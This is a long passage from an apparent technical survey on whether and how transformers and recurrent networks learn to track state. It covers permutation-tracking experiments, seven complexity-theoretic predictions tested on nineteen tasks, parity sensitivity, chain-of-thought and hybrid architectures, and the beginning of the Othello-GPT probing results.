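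That target seems to matter a great deal. When He and colleagues trained networks on only the final answer for five objects, the networks did not learn even the parity of lists of 16 to 64 permutations. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a transformer with 280 million parameters did not learn to track five objects from logs of program commands, where some logs revealed the state only every eight commands.

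### The same tests on other groups

Every permutation in A5 is even, so parity gives no information about the answer. But other groups have counterparts to parity. He and colleagues also tested A4 × Z5, a group with 60 elements. Counting alone can narrow the answer to four of them, and in theory a network of fixed depth can find the exact one. On lists of 64 and 128 elements, four-layer networks identified the right set of four at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but picked the right element only a quarter of the time. They had learned what counting can compute and were guessing among the four elements left. On lists of 128 permutations of five objects, all eight networks learned parity and then guessed among the 60 remaining arrangements.

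In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. For each position, they recorded the loop after which the answer stopped changing. As lists get longer, the number of loops before every answer settles should stay constant for a parallel algorithm, grow logarithmically for an associative one and linearly for a sequential one.

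The number of solved positions grew linearly with the number of loops, by one per loop in networks trained with as many loops as permutations and by two per loop in networks trained with half as many. Patching confirmed this. Corrupting the state at one position damaged only later positions, and the boundary between safe and vulnerable positions moved along the list at the same rate.

These networks could use a sequential method because the number of loops grew with the length of the list. But networks with too few loops for that method still tended to use it. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks on the 24 permutations of four objects with only about log₂ n + 3 loops for a list of length n, which is enough for a method that combines permutations in pairs. The networks still advanced about two positions per loop, and after eight loops they were right on only 69 per cent of the tokens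 in lists of 32. Zhang and colleagues attribute this tendency to the reuse of the same weights in every loop.

Their results also show that a task's complexity class can be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Tracking all 120 permutations of five objects and only the 60 in A5 are both NC1-complete. With as many loops as permutations, 8 of 22 networks learned A5 from scratch. No network learned all 120 under the standard training schedule, but all ten did when they first mastered combining two permutations. The obstacle was therefore the size of the table of combinations.

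Looped and ordinary transformers can also give different probe results on the same task. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave transformers the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node was a given number of steps from the start. In a looped network, the nodes along the route became readable one after another. In an ordinary 32-layer network that also solved the task, a probe for a four-step route found only the starting node in the first 25 layers, then all four later nodes between layers 26 and 30. This suggests a parallel algorithm, though the earlier layers may have done part of the work in a form that a linear probe could not read.

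### Larger models and plain English

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for step-by-step tracking in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The models read a description of objects being put into, taken out of or moved between seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one box. At the last token of the question, probes on CodeLlama for the location of each mentioned object were less than 30 per cent accurate (chance is about 12 per cent). Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90 per cent accurate (chance is about 50 per cent). That box's past contents did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents.

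Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant statements in parallel, and only after the question appears. They contrast this with the associative networks and suspect that the difference arises because their own texts name each object that moves. A list of permutations doesn't name the objects, so a network has to work through the permutations to find an object.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each test text described the contents of three boxes and then a swap between two of them. Patching indicated that the models kept the original pairing of boxes and objects and applied the swap only when answering the question. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per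 cent for the full model.

These results do not contradict those of Li, Guo and Andreas, because the tasks differ. After a single swap, a model can answer by looking up the other box. After 100 permutations of five objects, the answer depends on the whole list, so the model can't look it up in any one statement. Researchers would need much longer lists of swaps to test whether large pretrained models use the associative algorithm.

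## Seven theories tested on nineteen tasks

Researchers could not tell from theory alone which algorithm a network would learn for tracking shuffles. Altabaa and colleagues studied how well theory predicts a simpler outcome, whether a trained transformer solves a task at all. They compared seven theories with the performance of small transformers and pretrained language models on 19 tasks, and no theory explained all the results. A recent survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), calls linking formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

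### What each theory keeps and omits

Each theory replaces the transformer with a simpler object that is easier to prove things about.

Two theories assume hard attention, in which each head picks one position. With a causal mask, such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are patterns that can depend on the order of symbols but not on counting in cycles, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Without the mask, AC0 circuits can simulate these transformers. In both theories, a head can choose a position by its content but cannot average over many positions.

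TC0 is only an upper bound on soft-attention transformers, because its circuits can probably do things that no fixed-depth transformer can.

C-RASP, the programming language based on counting, gives a lower bound. Each count corresponds to a head that attends equally to every position so far, so C-RASP includes averaging but omits attention that depends on content.

Massively parallel computation (MPC) describes many computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange limited messages in rounds. In a transformer, each position corresponds to a computer and each layer to a round. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough. MPC limits communication but allows unlimited computation between rounds, far more than an MLP can do.

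The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) splits the input in two and lets only a summary of a bits and b tokens, chosen on the basis of the second part, pass from the first part to the second. A task is easy if fixed values of a and b are enough at every length and every split. Parity is easy because it needs only one bit. Majority, the task of deciding whether at least half the bits are 1, is hard because the running count takes about log₂ n bits. BAPO does not model depth, allows unlimited local computation, and has no proven relation to transformers.

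The last theory, sensitivity, is the only one about learnability. It comes from *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) and predicts that transformers will be hard to train on tasks where the answer depends on too many input bits at once.

The meaning of "easy" and "hard" depends on the theory. Under TC0, "easy" means only that the bound does not exclude the task, while under C-RASP it means that there is a program that solves the task. "Hard" under C-RASP means that no C-RASP program solves the task, so a transformer that learned it anyway would not contradict any theorem.

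### The tasks and the scores

In some of the tasks, the network must determine whether all the bits in a string are 1, whether any are, whether at least half are, or whether the number of 1s is odd. Other tasks require it to return the item at a given place in a list, or a combination of two or three such items. In the "sparse" tasks, the answer depends on two or three fixed positions that the network must learn from examples. The remaining tasks involve adding binary numbers, matching brackets, tracing repeated symbols back through a sequence, and answering questions about graphs.

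Altabaa and colleagues ran three kinds of test. For in-distribution learning, they trained a four-layer transformer of width 256 on inputs of one size, between 8 and 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They used from 256 to 65,536 training examples and five random seeds for each setting. For length generalization, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, trying three model sizes with nine position encodings. They also gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which are now well behind the strongest models. For these tests, they switched reasoning off and used sizes up to 128.

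For tasks with a single answer, they adjusted accuracy for guessing:

score = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Here a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. A score of 90 per cent counted as solving the task, which for parity means 95 per cent accuracy. The first test classed a task as easy if at least one network of size 256 reached this score. This rule is generous, because it classes the sparse version of parity as easy even though at most one of 25 training runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards.

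The table shows how many predictions matched the outcome. The last row gives the score of a rule that answers "hard" every time.

| Theory | In-distribution learning | Length generalization | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
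| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

Sensitivity has fewer predictions because it applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits. The length-generalization column leaves out three list-lookup tasks because the network only had to look up the first 20 places in that test, which is a different task. The last column leaves out the two sparse tasks because a prompt with three solved examples cannot reveal the hidden positions.

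TC0 and MPC do worse than the constant rule in all three columns, and every theory does worse than it for the pretrained models. Those models solved only two tasks at the largest size, which were checking whether all bits are 1 and whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed at majority and at looking up an item in a list, both of which the small transformers learned. The pretrained models and the small transformers have broadly the same architecture, so the difference must come from things the theories leave out, such as how a model splits text into tokens and what data it trained on.

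### "Hard" is the safer prediction

For in-distribution learning, the seven theories' predictions of "hard" were right in 34 of 40 cases, and their predictions of "easy" were right in 47 of 83. The theories overlap, so these successes are not independent. Twelve of the 34 come from two graph tasks that six theories classify as hard. Without those tasks, "hard" was still right in 22 of 28 cases.

The reliability of an "easy" label depends on the theory. The small transformers learned six of the seven tasks that were easy under C-RASP, but only eight of the 17 that were easy under TC0. A short program that uses only operations a transformer performs naturally is much better evidence that a transformer will learn a task than a bound that fails to exclude the task.

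Even so, success can depend on details that none of the theories covers. The only task that C-RASP wrongly predicted would be easy was balanced brackets of a single type with no limit on nesting. A C-RASP program for this task only has to count opening and closing brackets. The four-layer network, which used rotary position encodings, solved the task up to 64 pairs of brackets but not at 128 or 256. In the length-generalization test, however, one medium-sized network with no position encoding was trained on at most 32 pairs and remained accurate up to 256. The other four seeds of that configuration failed, as did the other 26 configurations. Other encodings worked better on other tasks.

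C-RASP also has the best score for length generalization among the six theories that make predictions for every task. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) cites earlier evidence that transformers generalize reliably to longer inputs on languages that C-RASP can define, and suggests that training finds mechanisms for these languages more robustly. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) uses C-RASP constructions to bound how many examples a network needs to learn a task.

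### Majority and one-hop induction

Majority is one of two tasks that show what happens when a theory omits something transformers do well. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all classify it as hard, because hard attention cannot aggregate the whole input. The small transformers learned majority at every size and generalised to longer strings. Soft attention makes the task simple because a head averages the bits and the MLP compares the average with one half.

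C-RASP has the opposite weakness. In k-hop induction, the network starts at the last symbol, finds its most recent earlier occurrence, and moves to the symbol just after it. It does this k times and reports where it ends up. In the sequence

c a d b a c d a

the last a also occurs at place 5, so one hop leads to the c at place 6. That c also occurs at place 1, so a second hop leads to the a at place 2.

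A transformer can make one hop with two layers, as Liu, Makkuva and Lee explain in *Sandbox for the Blackbox*. The first layer copies each symbol's predecessor into its vector. The second attends to positions whose stored predecessor matches the current symbol. Interpretability researchers have found such pairs of heads, called induction heads, in language models of many sizes.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express even one hop. They take any string of a's, b's and e's, and replace each a with qa, each b with qb and each e with ee. One hop from any q then leads to the letter after the previous q, which is the last a or b before that point. A program for one hop could therefore detect two b's with nothing but e's between them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows that C-RASP cannot do this.

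The small transformers learned one-hop induction anyway, and five of the 27 configurations generalised to size 256. They solved two hops only at size 8 and three hops at no size, so C-RASP's predictions for those tasks were right. But a known construction solves either task with three layers, and these transformers had four. C-RASP's explanation for the failures, that transformers cannot look things up by content, is wrong.

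A further experiment measured the cost of omitting content-dependent attention. The input is a list of L = 2ᵐ keys, each with an answer of +1 or −1, followed by one of the keys. A single soft-attention head can find the matching answer with vectors of m + 2 numbers. A C-RASP program has to store the whole list in its counts before the query arrives. With s counts, each between 0 and L, it can distinguish at most (L + 1)ˢ lists, but 2ᴸ lists are possible. So

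s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1).

For about a million keys, that means roughly 52,000 counts, compared with vectors of 22 numbers.

Trained networks with soft attention reached 100 per cent accuracy on lists of 4 to 64 keys. Those whose heads had to attend equally to all earlier tokens fell to about 55 per cent at 64 keys, close to chance, even with four layers and a width of 256. The bound for such networks doesn't explain this failure, because for 64 keys and 16-bit numbers it requires the heads to pass on only three coordinates in total, and these networks had about a thousand. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of learning may be part of the cause.

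### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the clearest failure of learning. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a training set of 65,536 examples repeats them many times. After training on such a set, the five networks were right on only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent of a sample of their own training examples.

Parity of eight bits is well within what these networks can express. Liu and colleagues describe a one-layer solution in which attention averages the bits and the MLP computes whether the count is odd. For eight bits, the average has only nine possible values, which the MLP must map alternately to 0 and 1. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all correctly predict failure, but their limits apply to computing parity at every length, so they cannot explain why networks failed to fit 256 strings.

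Hahn and Rofin offer an explanation based on average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function f at a string x of n bits is the number of single-bit flips that would change f(x). The average sensitivity, asₙ(f), is the mean of this number over all strings of length n.

For n = 3, flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is 3. For majority, the strings 000 and 111 have no sensitive bits, because two 1s or two 0s remain after any flip. Each of the other six strings has two. In 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. The average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2) / 8 = 1.5.

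The gap widens with length. A bit affects the majority only when all the other bits split evenly, which becomes rarer in longer strings.

| Length | Parity | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin's argument connects sensitivity to the network's weights:

1. When attention spreads over n tokens, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n.
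2. For parity, each of these tiny changes must reverse the output, so the network has to amplify them. It can use large weights or layer normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its coordinates, so it greatly magnifies differences between coordinates that are almost equal.
3. The amount of amplification needed grows at least in proportion to asₙ(f) / √(n log n), up to a small correction. This grows without limit for parity but not for majority.
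4. A small random change to the weights disturbs the nearly equal coordinates. Much of the amplification disappears, and the network computes a less sensitive function.

Suppose a network outputs exactly +1 or −1, and someone moves its weights a tiny distance in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long enough inputs, however tiny the distance, the mean squared change in the output is at least about

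asₙ(f) / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity, this is close to 1, the same error as a network that outputs 0 for every string. For majority, it approaches zero, so the theorem implies no difficulty. Weights that compute parity therefore sit at isolated points, with much worse weights all around them, and gradient descent has little to guide it there.

Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with length. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. They also trained networks on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by a random function. On the remaining strings, the networks' answers followed a less sensitive function than the true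 one.

The theorem does not fully explain the failure at eight bits. It concerns the limit of very long inputs, covers only transformers without a causal mask, and describes the weights that solve a task rather than how training proceeds. Some of Hahn and Rofin's networks did learn parity, including 39 at length 25. Altabaa and colleagues suspect only that sensitivity comes closest to the right mechanism.

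Low sensitivity also does not guarantee that training will succeed. The parity of two or three bits at positions given in the input depends on few bits, yet the small transformers did not learn it at the larger sizes. For addition, the theory applies to checking a proposed sum of two n-bit numbers, whereas the network in the experiment had to write out the sum. Checking has an average sensitivity of only (3n + 1) / 2ⁿ, or about 0.1 for n = 8, because almost every random proposal is wrong and the correct answer is nearly always "no".

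### Edges and paths in a graph

Two kinds of graph task show how much the training signal matters. In the edge existence task, the network reads a list of n directed edges among n nodes and decides whether a particular edge was on the list. For five of the six theories that apply, the predicted difficulty depends only on whether the theory allows a lookup in a growing list. Four of the six predict success, but the small transformers failed.

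Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and gave the network a label after every edge saying whether it was the one in question. The network now solved every size except 128, where its best score was 87 per cent, and one configuration generalised from 32 nodes to 256. Transformers of this kind can therefore perform the lookup, but they failed to learn it under the original training. Because the experiment made both changes at once, it doesn't show which of them helped. The shuffle-tracking networks, which learned parity over 100 permutations, also received the correct arrangement after every token.

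Reachability is the task of deciding whether a path connects two nodes. All six applicable theories classify it as hard. This is proven for AC0 but depends on conjectures for TC0 and MPC. The MPC conjecture is that it is hard to tell one large ring from two smaller ones. The small transformers failed as predicted, even on graphs with eight nodes.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the theories than it looks. The theories' limits apply as graphs grow, and Liu and colleagues warn that problems of practical size may fall well within them. The same networks had also failed to learn to look up a single edge when trained only on final answers. Altabaa and colleagues did not test reachability with extra labels, so their experiment cannot distinguish a limit on following paths from a failure to learn the first step.

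### From solved tasks to world models

Altabaa and colleagues measured the models' answers and did not probe their activations. But the solutions that training tends to find still matter for world-model claims, because a linear probe can read a state only if the network has computed it.

C-RASP can compute the robot vacuum's column from a log of compass moves, and the small transformers learned most tasks that C-RASP can express. Computing the vacuum's heading from a log of turns involves parity. TC0 can express that computation, but the transformers learned fewer than half of the tasks that TC0 can express, and parity was among the failures. Finding no heading in the activations is therefore not evidence that transformers can't compute it. A researcher could investigate whether training was the obstacle by checking accuracy on the training logs, adding a label for the heading after every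 move, or trying a different position encoding.

A network that predicts moves receives a target after every token. The bracket tasks are the closest match in this study, because the network had to predict which symbols could legally follow each bracket. With nesting limited to four levels, the four-layer networks solved these tasks at every size they trained on, with one or two types of bracket. But in the length-generalization test, no configuration trained on up to 32 pairs stayed accurate up to 256. Near-perfect prediction of legal continuations at familiar lengths can therefore come from a method that does not track the nesting in longer strings.

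## State tracking with written steps or recurrent layers

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through every list of swaps. This limit applies to a single forward pass, one trip through the layers that produces one token. But a language model can write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token takes a new pass, which can use all the tokens written so far. Writing therefore carries information from deep layers back to shallow ones, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out, and the network can process it again.

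Suppose objects A to E start at places 1 to 5, and the model writes the arrangement after each swap:

| Swap | Written arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1-3 | CBADE |
| 3-5 | CBEDA |
| 2-4 | CDEBA |
| 1-5 | ADEBC |

To write CDEBA, the model needs only the previous entry, CBEDA, and the swap 2-4. Attention can retrieve both, and a table of 120 arrangements by ten swaps covers every possible step. Each pass does the same small amount of work, regardless of how many swaps are in the list.

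### Which methods go beyond TC0

Written tokens, filler tokens (meaningless symbols added to the input) and repeated layers each give a transformer more computation. The table shows what each makes possible for an input of length n.

| Extra computation | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| A fixed number of repeats of some layers | only problems in TC0 |
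| Polynomially many filler tokens | exactly TC0 |
| Order log n written tokens | only problems in TC0 |
| Order log n repeats, plus filler tokens | exactly TC1, which contains NC1 |
| Order n written tokens | every automaton, including the one for five objects |
| Polynomially many written tokens | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In their proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by writing one token per step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that such proofs typically use the written tokens to track the machine's state and tape contents.

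To read a cell of the tape, the transformer must find earlier tokens with a matching number, such as the cell's position. Attention that averages over i tokens gives a count x only as x/i, so the same count gives different values at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by rescaling the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length one. For x = 3, the result is (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20 at every position, so attention can match equal counts.

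For order log n written tokens, they prove a weaker upper bound called L, the class of problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory. L contains NC1, so this bound alone doesn't exclude tracking five objects. A counting argument gives the tighter limit in the table. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of possible chains of c · log₂ n tokens is

V^(c · log₂ n) = n^(c · log₂ V),

which is polynomial in n. A circuit can examine all these chains in parallel and check, for every token in each, whether the transformer would have written it after the tokens before it. Only the real chain passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. The depth stays constant, so the computation is still in TC0.

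Transformers can solve more problems as the chain of thought grows beyond n steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that raising the number of steps from r to r^(1 + ε) makes new problems solvable for any ε > 0, given mild conditions on r. For example, some problems need more than order n steps but no more than order n^1.01.

These results assume that the precision of the network's numbers can grow with the logarithm of the total length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought, but that an agent combining such transformers with an external memory can.

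Filler tokens add less power than written steps because their content is fixed in advance. The network processes them all in the same pass, so they make the computation wider but not deeper. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that with n² filler tokens, each token can represent one pair of input positions, and each layer can evaluate one more level of a logical formula for all pairs at once. More tokens allow triples and larger combinations, and together these formulas can express every problem in TC0.

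Filler tokens can still help with tasks inside TC0. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) found that two-layer transformers learned parity with filler tokens but apparently could not learn it without them.

Repeating layers takes a transformer beyond TC0 only if the number of repeats grows with the input. About log n repeats are enough to track five objects and to decide whether a path connects two vertices of a graph. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with d layers can decide this for graphs with up to 2^((d − 20)/2) vertices, or 1,024 vertices with 40 layers. This construction doesn't apply to the four-layer networks that failed to learn the task on eight vertices.

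### Learning to write the states

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track permutations by writing out intermediate states.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to track five objects through a list of permutations from A5, writing out the arrangement after each one. The transformers were always right on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the completed chain of arrangements with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

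Networks trained to write only every second arrangement, or fewer, did no better than guessing. A transformer can easily combine two permutations in one pass, so training failed to find a solution that the architecture can express.

He and colleagues also gave the language model Qwen3-32B the A5 task in words, as rotations of an object. With its full chain, the model was right on 62 per cent of lists of four rotations and 29 per cent of lists of eight. With filler or no chain, it never exceeded 3 per cent. But without a chain it did equally badly on two groups whose tracking problems are in TC0, so the TC0 limit doesn't explain this failure.

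### Where a transformer computes the next state

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of transformers that write out their states. They used three groups of 60 elements: Z60 (addition modulo 60), A4 × Z5, and A5. The model read a list of elements, then wrote the running product up to each one. This task is NC1-complete only for A5.

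They first compared one-layer networks of width 512, training each on a million lists of one length at a time, up to length 100. The comparison models were:

- transformers with no chain, with filler tokens, with repeated layers and with recurrence
- two older recurrent networks, a simple one and an LSTM
- S4 and Mamba, two newer recurrent designs called state-space models

The transformer with a chain and the LSTM learned all three groups at every length. The other transformers failed on longer lists.

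In another test, each training list used elements from only one part of the group, while the test lists mixed elements from different parts. The transformer with a chain remained perfect, but the LSTM did not. The comparison was uneven because the LSTM labelled each input element instead of writing a chain after the list. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the LSTM's failure.

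They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on lists of 2 to 20 elements. To find where the model computes the next state, they applied activation patching to one MLP or attention head at a time, using pairs of prompts with different next states. For A5, the most important components were the first MLP, at the position of the next input element, and the MLPs of the last few layers, at the final position. On average, the last MLP contributed 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's score.

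The next state depends only on the previous state and the next element. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 such pairs, and exactly 60 lead to each state. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues took the 60 pairs for which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They could assign 90 per cent of the neurons in the last MLP to a state this way. The threshold was a loose one, an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.2, though random neurons would average only 0.017. About 15.5 per cent of the neurons matched a state perfectly.

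They also measured the overlap between the sets of neurons, N and N′, that two prompts activate:

overlap = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

If the neurons represent states, the overlap should be 1 for two prompts that lead to the same state and 0 for two that lead to different states. The average score was 0.991, using the overlap for same-state pairs and 1 − overlap for different-state pairs.

This is good evidence that the late MLPs compute the transitions between states. But like the networks trained on shuffles, this one had to output the state, so its world model is not emergent.

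The network also failed to generalise to longer lists, though it did somewhat better when Zhang and colleagues removed its position encodings. Trained on lists of up to 20 elements, it was 99 per cent accurate at length 20, 53 per cent at 23 and zero at 30, while the LSTM stayed at 100 per cent. A transformer that writes out steps can in principle track state at any length, but this one learned a method that worked only near the lengths it had seen.

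### Why some recurrent layers are no stronger

A recurrent layer carries a state from token to token, so it seems to avoid the limit without writing anything. State-space models update this state with a linear rule:

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input at token i, hᵢ is the state, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Merrill and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba are nevertheless in TC0. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

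hᵢ = Σⱼ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ xⱼ,

so the hard part is multiplying the A matrices. In S4 they are all the same, and the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba they are diagonal, and the product reduces to separate products of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both. In experiments on A5, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew, as transformers do.

Merrill and colleagues describe two changes that remove the limit. The first applies a nonlinear function at every update, which turns the layer into a traditional recurrent network but makes it harder to train in parallel. The second lets each token determine a full matrix Aᵢ instead of a diagonal one. A matrix can then represent a swap by exchanging two entries of the state, and multiplying the matrices tracks the objects. One such layer can simulate any automaton and still combine the matrices in parallel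 in about log n stages.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer, uses a restricted version of the second change. Apart from a decay factor, its transition matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where the token determines a number β and a vector k of length one. For k = (1, −1)/√2, two values of β give:

```
β = 1:   ½ ½      β = 2:   0 1
         ½ ½               1 0
```

The matrix for β = 1 replaces both entries with their average, so the original entries can't be recovered, while the matrix for β = 2 swaps them. The original design restricts β to at most 1. Allowing values up to 2 lets the eigenvalue 1 − β be negative, and with this extension Gated DeltaNet can track five objects.

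Earlier work proved that such layers need negative eigenvalues to compute parity in exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a layer that computes parity without them by exploiting rounding. Trained networks without negative eigenvalues also succeeded on the benchmark's tasks for solvable groups, a class that includes parity.

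### What Olmo Hybrid predicted and measured

A recurrent layer's state has a fixed size, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long list. Attention can look up any item in a list but has trouble tracking changes. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted that a network with both kinds of layer could solve tasks that neither can solve alone.

One example is a short program that stores a list of bits and assigns each of five variables a position in that list. The program then swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must output the bit at the first variable's current position. A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can provably do this at any length. No recurrent network with a bounded state can, and neither can a fixed-depth transformer if TC0 ≠ NC1. With filler tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1.

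Small trained networks behaved as predicted. The hybrid's accuracy stayed essentially perfect with 128 bits and 128 swaps, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse as the task grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 per cent (guessing gives 50). The training programs included checks that revealed intermediate states, so these networks, like those trained on shuffles, had extra help in learning to track state.

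The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid in which three quarters of the layers were recurrent, and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to handle long inputs.

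These gains don't show that the large model tracks state better. On code, the motivating example, the model scored 2.5 points below Olmo 3 after pretraining and only 0.8 points above it after the next training stage. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tested open pretrained models, including hybrids, on state tracking. These models did well when variables kept their first value, did worse when later values replaced earlier ones, and failed completely on the hardest level, which includes arbitrary swaps. Commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels but scored nearly zero on the hardest problems.

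### Where to look for the state

Suppose a researcher gives a reasoning model a long list of swaps, trains a probe on the activations at the end of the list, and can't recover the final arrangement. The model may still be able to track the objects by writing out each arrangement and reading it back. The probe covers only a single pass, before the model writes these steps, so it misses any state that depends on the written text.

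After the model has written CDEBA, finding that arrangement in the activations at a later token isn't evidence of a learned world model, because a probe could also find it in the raw text.

Editing the text is a better test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced earlier states in the chain with false ones but left the latest state correct, the network's next step was still almost always right. When they changed the latest state, accuracy fell to about 1.7 per cent. The network was therefore relying on the most recent written state. A more specific test would check whether the next state follows from the false one.

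The network can hold the state in its activations as well as in the text. After Zhang and colleagues trained the network on chains with false entries, it was right 89.6 per cent of the time even when the latest state in the chain was false. It had learned to recover the correct state from its activations at the token before the false entry. When they blocked attention to that token in the last layer, a probe could no longer find the correct next state.

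A chain can also hold the state in a form that people cannot read, in which case a researcher may need to train a probe on the written tokens themselves. The theorems by He and colleagues about erasing the chain don't assume that its text is understandable or that it accurately describes the model's reasoning.

In a hybrid model, the state may be stored in the matrix that a recurrent layer carries from token to token. At each token, the layer outputs only the product of this matrix and one query vector. A probe on the activations between layers can therefore miss information that a probe on the matrix would find.

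## Othello: reading the board from a transformer trained on moves

Othello-GPT, the subject of the best-known world-model claim, takes a list of moves and predicts the next one. It never receives or outputs a board, unlike the networks trained on shuffles, which had to output every arrangement.

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

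Suppose D4 and E5 start black, and D5 and E4 start white. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies at C6, which traps the same disc between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. D5 does not appear in the move list "C5, C6", so a network can only work out its colour from moves on other squares.

### Nonlinear probes

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer of width 512 on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02 per cent.

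They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes reached only 79.6 per cent accuracy at best, compared with 71 to 73 per cent on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3 per cent on the trained network but only about 74 per cent on the random one. This partly answers the worry that the nonlinear probe was working out the board from the moves itself, because the random network's activations also carry information about the moves, and the probe could not accurately reconstruct the board from it.

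Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. That conclusion didn't last.

### Mine, yours or empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

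A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m · t.

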